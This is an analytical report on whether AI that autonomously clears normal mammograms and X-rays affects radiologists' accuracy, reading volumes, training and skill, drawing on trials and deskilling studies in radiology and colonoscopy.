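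Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between rare and very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been slow to learn what the rarest items looked like, so the gap may not be purely a matter of willingness. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that individual signs of cancer are much rarer than cancer itself. Architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. If AI cleared scans on AITIC's scale but cleared none with this sign, the sign would appear in at most 0.14% of the remaining scans, which is still very rare.

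AITIC's results are consistent with radiologists using a looser criterion for recall once the normal scans are gone. On the scans that AI did not clear, radiologists in the AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 187 under standard reading, and recalled at least 15% more women. But they also had AI support, which could explain both increases even if removing the normal scans had no effect.

### Shorter lists that nobody read

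Some of the most reassuring studies of AI clearance can't show whether radiologists read differently once the normal scans are gone. One of them, a Korean simulation, used chest X-rays from 1,964 outpatients. Radiologists reading all of the X-rays without AI caught 82.6% of the abnormal ones, with a specificity of 86.7%. In a scenario where AI ruled the least suspicious half normal and radiologists read the rest with AI support, 83.5% of the abnormal X-rays were caught and specificity was 90.4%.

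The radiologists read the X-rays with and without AI, and the researchers then calculated what would have happened if AI had removed half of them. They calculated no loss of sensitivity, even when the reduction was 70%. But the radiologists appear to have made their decisions in sessions that still included the easy normal scans, rather than while working through the shorter list.

In Yoo and colleagues' study, nine readers each read 480 chest X-rays, once without AI and once with it. The researchers then counted as correctly read the 188 normal X-rays that AI would have removed, and kept the readers' unaided decisions on the rest. Thoracic radiologists' specificity rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. It could not have fallen, because the calculation erased every false alarm on the removed X-rays and changed nothing else. Sensitivity could not change, since AI had removed none of the 28 abnormal X-rays.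 These are useful estimates of the AI's own errors, but they assume, without testing it, that readers would make the same decisions on the remaining X-rays.

### The normals that are left

AI clears the scans it rates as most clearly normal. Radiologists may still see many normal scans but very few easy ones, because the normal scans that remain will tend to show dense tissue, old scars, or the effects of surgery or patient movement.

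Removing normal scans would make radiologists look worse even if they read exactly as before. Suppose a radiologist raises 30 false alarms on 1,000 normal scans, a specificity of 97%. AI then clears 640 of those scans, none of which the radiologist would have flagged. The same 30 false alarms now fall among 360 scans, so specificity drops to 92%, although the radiologist has made the same decision about every remaining patient. A service that compared the two figures could easily mistake the drop for deskilling. The fair comparison is with the same radiologist's earlier results on scans that the AI would not have cleared.

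Nash and colleagues worry that losing normal scans will disturb radiologists' calibration, but they do not predict in which direction. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would call more scans abnormal. Experiments on sorting images into categories suggest the opposite, at least when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. By the same logic, a radiologist who sees more disease might reserve "abnormal" for more obvious cases and call subtle ones normal. Researchers have not reliably found this shift in search tasks, but nobody has tested removing the easy normal scans and leaving the hard ones, as AI clearance would.

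Radiologists will also know that every scan they read is one the AI did not clear. According to HealthExec, the radiologist Saurabh Jha has made a similar point about software that moves urgent scans up the queue. Because a scan's position reveals the AI's assessment of it, he says, radiologists may see abnormalities that aren't there or hedge in their reports.

When AI clears normal scans, radiologists know that it declined to clear every scan they still read. In screening, this should carry little weight, because only about 2% of uncleared mammograms in AITIC showed a detected cancer. But a radiologist who notices a faint shadow may treat the AI's decision as a second opinion in favour of cancer. If the AI held the scan back because of the same shadow, the radiologist would be counting one piece of evidence twice. This argument about how radiologists might reason has only modest support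 from the experiments on expectation.

### Tired readers

Easy scans may also give readers a rest. Nash and colleagues expect the remaining work to be more tiring because more of it will be complex or subtle. In AITIC, standard reading led to about 5 recalls per 100 scans, while the AI strategy led to about 15 per 100 scans that radiologists still read. A batch of the same size would therefore contain about three times as many difficult decisions.

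*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest evidence on fatigue. It reanalyses six experiments in which between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal. Readers' sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. Over 60 bone X-rays, sensitivity hardly changed but specificity rose by 27 points. In the experiments with timing data, readers also spent less time on each case as the session went on.

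In all three experiments, readers became less inclined to call an image abnormal, although the prevalence effect should have made them more inclined as they learned how many abnormal images there were. Tiredness may therefore work against the extra alertness on a list with many abnormal scans, and could eventually outweigh it. The mammography sessions, which were shorter at 27 or about 50 cases, showed no such decline, and sensitivity rose by 15 points in the 27-case sessions.

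None of these experiments compared a list with a high share of abnormal scans to an ordinary one, so the decline may be due more to the length of the session than to the share of abnormal images. They still suggest that a hospital should be careful about how it uses the time that clearance saves. A radiologist who used to read 100 scans in a sitting could stop after the 40 harder ones that remain, or keep going until they have read 100 harder ones.

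## How many scans must a reader see to stay good?

Researchers haven't found a clear minimum. In mammography, readers who see more scans each year raise fewer false alarms but are about as good at finding cancers as those who see fewer, and practice may be only part of the reason. Programmes still set minimums, from 480 scans a year in the United States to 5,000 in England. If AI cleared as large a share of scans as in AITIC, the Spanish trial, a service whose readers now average 5,000 a year would have to cut nearly two-thirds of its readers to maintain that average. If it kept them all, each would read far fewer scans but just as many difficult ones.

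### Fewer false alarms, about the same number of cancers

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in the English programme, who read 6.1 million women's mammograms between April 2014 and March 2017. The researchers used only decisions readers made as first reader, because many second readers were not blinded. The table gives their model's estimates for different workloads.

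| Women's mammograms read per year | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

On average, a reader who sees 2,000 scans a year therefore raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 women, and a reader who sees 10,000 raises about 37. Readers with the same workload differed a great deal.

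The English data contain one hint that low-volume readers also miss more cancers. For every 1,000 women, first readers who read 2,000 scans a year missed 0.97 cancers that the second reader caught, compared with 0.46 for those who read 15,000. But these figures depend partly on which readers are paired and whose opinion prevails at arbitration.

Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues found a similar pattern among 121 Norwegian radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. Sensitivity rose only from 87% at 100 readings a year to 90% at 10,000, while the false positive rate fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Consensus meetings then lowered the false positive rates to 2.5% and 2.2%, removing most of the difference. In Norway, the extra false positives from low-volume radiologists mainly took up colleagues' time in meetings, but in a service with one reader per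 scan, more women would be recalled.

In the United States, Diana Buist and colleagues compared the workloads of 120 radiologists with their results on 783,965 screening mammograms. Those who read more raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, according to Group Health Research Institute, where Buist worked. But Buist adds in *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures* that reading volume explained little of the variation between radiologists.

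Some studies found no link between volume and performance. The English article cites a Scottish study of 37 readers in which volume made no difference to any measure, although a study of the same size in the East Midlands found lower recall among high-volume readers. In an older study of 124 American radiologists, those who read more scans caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Once the researchers allowed for how readily each radiologist called a scan abnormal, volume made no difference.

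*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports a Spanish test in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms had a sensitivity of 85%, and the seven who didn't had 84%. Specificity differed more, at 66% and 56%. Among the 21, annual reading volume had no measurable effect on accuracy.

The main exception is calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. In a study described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Experience, Breast Density and Screening Mammography*, radiologists needed to read more than 150 cases a week, well above 5,000 a year, to correctly identify 80% of malignant calcifications. An average across all cancers could hide a loss of skill on one kind.

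### Practice, selection or long sessions

If practice makes readers better, giving them fewer scans could make them worse. But services may also give more scans to readers who are already good, in which case clearance would do less harm. The English researchers could not tell these explanations apart, and they had no data on readers' years of experience.

They suggest, as a third explanation, that people with large workloads read in longer sessions. Specificity may rise as a session goes on, as it did with bone X-rays in the fatigue experiments, so some of the apparent skill of high-volume readers could be a growing reluctance to call scans abnormal.

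The Norwegian figures on career totals are better evidence that practice helps. Radiologists' false positive rate before consensus was 6.7% at 500 career readings, 3.6% at 20,000 and 3.2% at 100,000. Every radiologist starts at zero, so selection is a less likely explanation for the early improvement, though weaker readers may have dropped out. Sensitivity did not improve with career volume; it was 89% at 500 readings and 85% at 180,000.

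If skill depends mostly on career experience, an established reader may lose little when the workload shrinks. But in one result cited in the English article, years of experience did not make up for reading fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year, as measured on test sets. None of these researchers followed experienced readers through a fall in volume, which clearance could cause.

### Where the minimums come from

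England's minimum of 5,000 readings a year applies to every reader, including those who work from home, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*. The minimum was originally based on expert opinion. In the English study, 42% of readers appeared to read fewer than 5,000, probably because the count left out mammograms of women with symptoms, which can make up 1,000 of the 5,000.

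US federal regulations (eCFR) require physicians who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 over 24 months. The FDA's *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996) gave the same figure as an average of 40 a month. The agency drew on its staff's expertise and research, an advisory committee and public comments. Some commenters feared that rural radiologists would not see enough patients, but the agency refused to set a lower standard for them. The committee discussed testing physicians' proficiency directly but did not recommend it.

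A radiologist who reads only the minimum number of mammograms required in the US gets very little practice with cancer. Diana Miglioretti, quoted by Yee in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, points out that at five cancers per 1,000 exams, some radiologists would see only two cancers a year.

Other countries' requirements fall in between. Australia requires 2,000 a year, and most Canadian provinces require at least 1,000, up from 480, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*. The European Commission now suggests 3,500 to 11,000, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

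Buist's team estimated that requiring US radiologists to read at least 1,500 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 117,000 women a false alarm annually. But 38% of the radiologists in the study read fewer than that, and some might give up mammography. The rule could reduce false alarms even if reading more scans improved nobody's skill, because it would push out the radiologists who raise the most false alarms.

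All these rules count scans regardless of what they show. That is reasonable while readers see roughly the same mix, but a reader whose AI clears the easy scans could fall below the minimum while still reading most of the difficult ones.

### What does an easy normal scan teach?

People get better at telling similar things apart through repeated exposure, which psychologists call "perceptual learning". A mammography reader has to learn how much healthy breasts vary, including which dense patches and old scars are harmless. The volume studies fit this idea fairly well, since high-volume readers differ from low-volume readers mainly in recalling fewer healthy women.

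But those studies can't separate the effect of normal scans from that of cancers, because a reader with twice the workload sees twice as many of both. They also can't separate easy normal scans from hard ones, and AI removes mostly the easy ones. A reader may learn more from a harmless shadow that resembles a tumour than from a clearly normal scan.

The way readers get feedback is another reason to doubt that easy normal scans teach them much. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, suggest that readers may learn to avoid false alarms and to detect cancers through two separate processes. Readers learn about false alarms from consensus meetings and follow-up test results, because most of the women they recall turn out to be healthy. Detecting cancer depends more on good initial training and spending enough time on each scan.

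A reader who passes an easy normal scan usually hears nothing more about it. Most scans that start a discussion are ones AI would leave in the list. In PRAIM, the German study, leaving the scans labelled normal unread would have cut recalls by 15%, so readers would still have had most of their feedback from recalls. English readers also get other feedback under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*. They discuss their own recall and detection rates at an annual appraisal, take part in reviews of interval cancers, and compare their results on external test schemes with their results in practice.

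Some American evidence suggests that radiologists can detect cancer well when a higher share of their scans show cancer. According to Buist's slides, radiologists whose work was more heavily weighted towards screening had lower sensitivity than those who also read many diagnostic mammograms, which women have because of a symptom or a suspicious screen. *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) then looked at how often 96 radiologists did the follow-up imaging on women they had recalled themselves.

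| Own recalls followed up per year | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% |

The researchers conclude that radiologists may perform better when they see the outcomes of their own recalls. But the figures fit a difference in willingness to recall at least as well. Both rows imply a *d*′ of about 2.4, so the two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from healthy breasts. Radiologists who recall more women also have more of their own recalls to follow up, so the high recall rate may have led to the extra follow-up rather than resulted from it.

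Nash and colleagues may still be right to worry about calibration. Easy normal scans might help readers notice slightly odd ones by giving them a standard for comparison, and readers may not realize they depend on it. Testing this would require giving two groups of readers the same hard scans for months, with only one group also reading easy ones.

### Learning what normal looks like

Seeing fewer normal scans would harm trainees more than established readers, whose experience might protect them. Trainees also seem to take a long time to learn to recognise healthy tissue. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, radiographers tested after six months of training caught a median of 73.3% of the cancers but also flagged 49.5% of the women without cancer. The test was deliberately hard, and American radiologists who had read the same films in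 practice had flagged 39% of the healthy women and caught 13 of the 15 cancers.

Rosenberg and Seidenwurm point out that in Norway, readers' false positive rates stay high for the first 20,000 readings of their careers. A new reader who reads 5,000 scans a year reaches that total in four years. At 1,820 a year, the figure for a service that kept all its readers after clearance, it would take eleven. This comparison overstates the delay if readers learn mostly from hard scans, since a new reader would still see those at the same rate.

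Clearance could improve training in one respect, by showing trainees more cancers. To qualify in the United States, a physician must generally interpret 240 mammograms under supervision within six months. Those 240 scans would include about one cancer if they came from an ordinary screening list with five cancers per 1,000 women, and about five if they came from the scans that AITIC's AI did not clear.

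In chest imaging, the effect on trainees depends on where they work. In the NHS trial by Storey and colleagues, about 43% of the X-rays left after AI clearance would still have been normal, so hospital trainees would see plenty of normal scans. At the Lithuanian clinic where AI reports about 80% of occupational health X-rays, a trainee would see few healthy chests. Doctors who learned mainly from hospital patients might then know less about what is normal in a healthy 25-year-old.

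Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees selected lists of normal cases, or having them write a second report on X-rays that AI has cleared. Services would have plenty of material, because the cleared scans stay in the archive. At the Aberdeen average of 59 seconds per read, 5,000 archived mammograms would take about 82 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Trainees would need longer, and a supervisor would have to check their work. They might also read with less care when no patient depends on the result.

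Good training can make up for a lack of prior experience reading scans. In the English data, radiographers who had completed an accredited course and worked as advanced practitioners had similar recall and cancer detection rates to radiologists. But those radiographers learned in a system where people still read every scan, and under the *Arbitration guidance*, a new consultant radiologist should have read more than 5,000 films as a trainee before settling other readers' disagreements.

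### Fifteen readers or forty

A service that screens 100,000 women a year and has two people read every scan needs 200,000 readings, or 40 readers doing 5,000 each. AITIC's AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings, which would leave 72,800. The service could keep about 15 readers at nearly 5,000 readings a year each, or all 40 at about 1,800. The last row of the table counts every cancer that either of AITIC's strategies found.

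| Per reader, per year | Before clearance | 15 readers kept | 40 readers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans read | 5,000 | 4,850 | 1,820 |
| Scans that AI would not clear | 1,820 | 4,850 | 1,820 |
| Scans that AI would clear | 3,180 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancers in the scans read | 40 | about 100 | 39 |

If the service keeps 40 readers, each still sees as many hard scans as before. They lose only the scans that AI classifies as clearly normal, and about one cancer a year. If it keeps 15, each sees more than twice as many hard scans as before, but no longer sees the easy normal ones. Keeping up the number of scans each person reads therefore does not preserve the old mix of easy and hard scans.

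At face value, the English figures suggest that 40 readers each reading 1,820 scans a year would recall about a tenth more women than they did on 5,000, and find as many cancers. Even that may be too pessimistic, because all 1,820 scans would be of the kind that AI leaves for readers, whereas an English reader on 2,000 ordinary scans would see only about 730 of that kind.

All 40 readers would nevertheless break England's rule, so the programme would have to change it or let most of them stop reading. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that minimums should also require a number of detected cancers, some of which could come from sets of old scans chosen to include extra cancers. A rule based on cancers would treat the 40 readers much the same before and after clearance.

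Keeping 15 readers maintains each one's reading volume but leaves fewer people to step in if the service has to return to full reading. The other 25 would not necessarily lose their jobs. In 2024, 95 Norwegian radiologists shared about 494,000 screen readings, or 5,200 each, which took up only 9% of radiologists' working time at the breast centres. After a cut of AITIC's size, 36 of them could do all the reading at 5,000 each a year. The other 59 could carry on with biopsies and patients with symptoms, but would gradually fall out of practice at reading screening mammograms.

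Staff shortages make the choice less stark. Nash and colleagues expect the UK's shortfall of radiologists to grow from 30% to 40% by 2028. If the service in the example had only 28 of its 40 readers, each would have to read about 7,100 scans a year. A 30% cut in readings would bring that back to 5,000 without any readers leaving. AITIC's cut would bring it to 2,600, below both the English minimum and the European range. The radiologist shortfall is only a rough guide to staffing in screening, because radiographers made up 41% of the readers in the English study.

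Clearing mammograms would also do little for a general shortage of radiologists, because screen reading is a small part of their work. A 63.6% cut in screen reading would free about 4.1 of the 70.7 radiologist positions at Norway's breast centres, based on figures in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If recalls also rose by 14.8%, as they did in AITIC, assessing the extra women would take up about 0.9 of those 4.1 positions.

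## Has working with AI weakened clinicians' unaided skill?

Clinicians who get used to AI help sometimes detect fewer abnormalities when they work without it, but the loss may be short-lived, and some studies have found none. In the best-known study, Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in fewer patients on days without AI than they had before their clinics introduced it. In the closest radiology study, three radiologists reported fewer lung nodules just after they stopped using AI, but more than ever three months later. These clinicians still examined every patient on their lists, whereas autonomous clearance removes some cases from those lists. No study appears to have measured clinicians' skill under autonomous clearance.

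### Lost, never learned or out of habit

Deskilling here means losing a skill through lack of unaided practice. For example, a radiologist who misses a nodule after two years of working with AI may have lost the ability to recognise it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the result of many decisions to delegate, each of which may be reasonable. According to the paper, deskilling is fairly easy to detect, because the clinician used to do better, and in principle easy to reverse by resuming unaided practice.

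A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned to recognise a nodule. Germenis (2026) describes this worry in *Ontological deskilling*, and some writers call the problem "never-skilling". It is harder to spot than the loss of an existing skill because the trainee has no better past performance to compare with. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) adds "mis-skilling", where people build their skills on flawed AI output.

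A clinician may also keep the ability to recognise the nodule but search less carefully because the software usually points it out. Careful searching may take a while to return once the AI is off. Patients scanned in the meantime are at just as much risk as if the clinician had lost the skill, but the problem should pass without retraining. A single test of unaided performance can't show whether the clinician has lost the skill or only the habit, since they would find fewer nodules in either case.

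### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done in the three months or so before the AI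 was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after, 1,443 in total, all without AI.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
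| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell at all four centres, but very unevenly. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five female endoscopists, who did about a quarter of the colonoscopies, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

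### What else changed that winter

The study compares one autumn with the winter that followed, so anything else that changed between the two could have caused the drop in the detection rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference (the odds ratio was 0.70 before and 0.69 after). Age and sex therefore probably don't explain the drop, although the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

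Workload is a more serious problem. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. The study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to settle this. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder but did not adjust for it.

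Colonoscopies done with AI in the same months also had a lower detection rate than before, at 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues think this suggests that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI makes endoscopists in the comparison group worse. But detection would also fall both with and without AI if the endoscopists were rushed or their new patients had fewer adenomas.

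The researchers also argue that gradual changes are an unlikely explanation, because experienced endoscopists' skills would hardly change within a few months. Osmani uses the same point to question deskilling, asking whether a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months or had just changed habits.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, as the adenoma detection rate did, but the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the data are compatible with a drop of almost half in their detection.

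In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists with a reliable tool to detect growths may put less effort into constant vigilance and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging what they find. In a reply printed alongside, the study's researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

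### 980 lung scans, read three times

The closest study in radiology is *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). Three senior radiologists had reported 980 chest CT scans before their hospital introduced AI for finding lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. After about 26 months of routine AI use, they stopped using it and each reread unaided the scans he or she had originally reported. Three months later, still without AI, they read them all again.

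| | Scans with a reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Just after stopping AI | 260 (26.5%) |
| Three months after stopping | 423 (43.2%) |

Nobody established which scans contained nodules. The 110 scans in which the radiologists reported nodules at the first reading but not the second may have contained real nodules that they missed the second time, or specks that they had reported unnecessarily the first time. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, and radiologists differ in whether they report very small nodules. So the percentages measure how often these three radiologists reported nodules, not how often they were right.

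The setting also changed, from ordinary clinical work in the first reading to exercises in the later two, which used the images alone and had no patient waiting for the result. Radiologists may be less careful in an exercise, which could explain part of the fall. The change in setting can't explain the rise from 26.5% to 43.2%, because both of those readings were exercises. But the radiologists had seen the same scans only three months before the third reading, and they may have remembered some or guessed what the study was about.

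If the fall and recovery are real, they look more like a change of habit than a loss of ability. The radiologists recovered without any reported retraining, and ended up reporting more nodules than they had before using AI. The change was also concentrated in tiny nodules, which readers have to search for patiently and then decide whether to report. A radiologist who had lost the ability to recognize nodules would probably have trouble with larger ones too.

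Recovery after three months of reading without AI doesn't rule out deskilling, because clinicians could have relearned the skill through practice in that time. Testing them a week or two after they stopped using AI would have helped distinguish relearning from a change of habit. A quick recovery would suggest habit, while a gradual one would fit relearning better.

### Three years with the AI left on

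A larger study from Beijing followed radiologists for longer, but did not test them without AI after they started using it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, examined reports on 12,889 patients at two hospitals where a junior radiologist drafts each report and a senior one corrects it. This let the researchers count how often the juniors missed a nodule that the seniors then added.

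At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, which introduced AI in January 2019, the juniors' miss rate fell from 8.4% before AI to 7.1% in the first year with AI and 4.1% in the third. False positives rose from 2.4% before AI to 13.3% in the second year, then fell to 8.6% in the third. At the other hospital, which the researchers followed for only a few months after it introduced AI, the miss rate barely changed.

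These results are reassuring about how juniors perform with AI, but they don't rule out a considerable loss of unaided skill, because the AI may have found nodules that the juniors would have missed alone. The seniors who set the standard also had access to the AI. If they had become less careful in the same way, they would have corrected fewer reports, and the juniors would have appeared to improve.

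### Endoscopists who kept their skill

The best evidence against lasting deskilling comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed in three successive phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. Before the study, six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

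| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A drop as steep as the Polish one would have taken their rate to about 22%, just outside that range.

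Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill among the Norwegians may therefore have faded after they stopped, as it seems to have done among Wu's radiologists.

But AI did not raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate while they were using it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked the tool. People who never came to rely on an AI are unlikely to do much worse without it. The study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, whereas the fall in Wu's study was mainly in nodules of 5 mm or smaller, so the researchers could have missed a temporary lapse in noticing very small growths. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies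 in the last phase, and all seven were still gaining experience throughout the study.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the timing explanation. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the study followed endoscopists at one centre for three years while they worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland. Their detection rate without AI did not fall. It rose among those who started at 25% or higher and stayed about the same among the rest. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill from using it.

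*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the study team, responds that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, averaging about 2 cm across, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. Lesions that large should be hard to overlook with or without AI, so the reply is fairly convincing, and the cancer figures are weak evidence about the endoscopists' skill.

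### People who learn with AI

Experiments outside medicine give some reason to worry about trainees. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants did better with AI help, but afterwards did worse without it and gave up more readily. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%.

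In both cases AI could produce the answer, leaving people with less to work out. A tool that marks polyps may teach more, because trainees can look at the marked spot and see what they overlooked. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study, compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. The AI-trained group had better quality measures, but with so few people, one or two gifted trainees could have produced the difference.

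The Norwegian results also show no sign that AI held back less experienced endoscopists. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had learned the basics without AI.

### How later papers describe the evidence

Some later papers make the Polish study sound stronger than it is. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, says that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to AI or no AI to compare quality before and after exposure. Random assignment only decided which days had AI after its introduction. The comparison that showed the fall did not use random assignment, because it was between colonoscopies done before and after the AI arrived. The editorial on the Japanese study wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced.

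Sánchez is more careful in a review of AI and clinical reasoning that covers work up to August 2026. The review's main findings rest on nine studies, and only the Polish one measured unaided skill after exposure to AI. Sánchez classes such evidence as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or from designs open to confounding, and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) finds no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound, and bases its concern on other kinds of imaging and on theory.

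In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says more research is needed to confirm the effect.

### Helping with a scan and taking it away

In all of these clinical studies, AI changed how clinicians examined cases, but they still examined every one. The Polish endoscopists did more colonoscopies after AI was introduced, so a lack of practice cannot explain why they found less. Clearance, by contrast, would reduce the number of scans clinicians read, and they might read the rest with or without AI help.

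If radiologists read the remaining scans without AI, they search each one themselves instead of waiting for AI marks. They would get constant practice, on difficult scans, at the careful searching that may have lapsed in Poland and among Wu's radiologists. The Polish and lung nodule results therefore give little reason to expect this form of clearance to make radiologists worse. Losing the easy normal scans might still weaken their skill, but neither study tested that.

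If radiologists have AI help with the remaining scans, as in AITIC, the lung nodule study is much more relevant. Radiologists could come to depend on the software's marks and report fewer findings for a time if it failed. The cause would be the AI help rather than clearance, since the same could happen in a service that used AI on every scan and cleared none. A hospital that introduced both together would have trouble telling which had weakened its radiologists' skill.

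The fall just after Wu's radiologists stopped using AI is also a warning for any service that has to go back to reading every scan at short notice. Its radiologists might lose their AI marks on the same day that the easy normal scans return. After months of reading a higher share of abnormal scans, they could also make the opposite error to Wu's radiologists and at first call too many scans abnormal, if the prevalence effect works in clinics as it does in laboratories.

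The reassuring results don't apply to clearance either. The Norwegian and Japanese endoscopists examined normal bowels throughout, so their steady performance doesn't show that skill survives when clinicians stop seeing normal cases. Any benefit trainees get from seeing the AI's marks would also be missing for cleared scans, because nobody opens them.

Radiotherapy is a case closer to disuse, because AI can do a whole task there that staff used to do themselves. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a department where AI helped to plan radiation treatment. At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the staff who work out radiation doses, to create a plan without AI. They called the result a vivid example of a skill losing its sharpness through disuse. An informal exercise with a couple of people is very weak evidence, and the staff still had to check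 the AI's plans, whereas no clinician checks a scan that AI has cleared.

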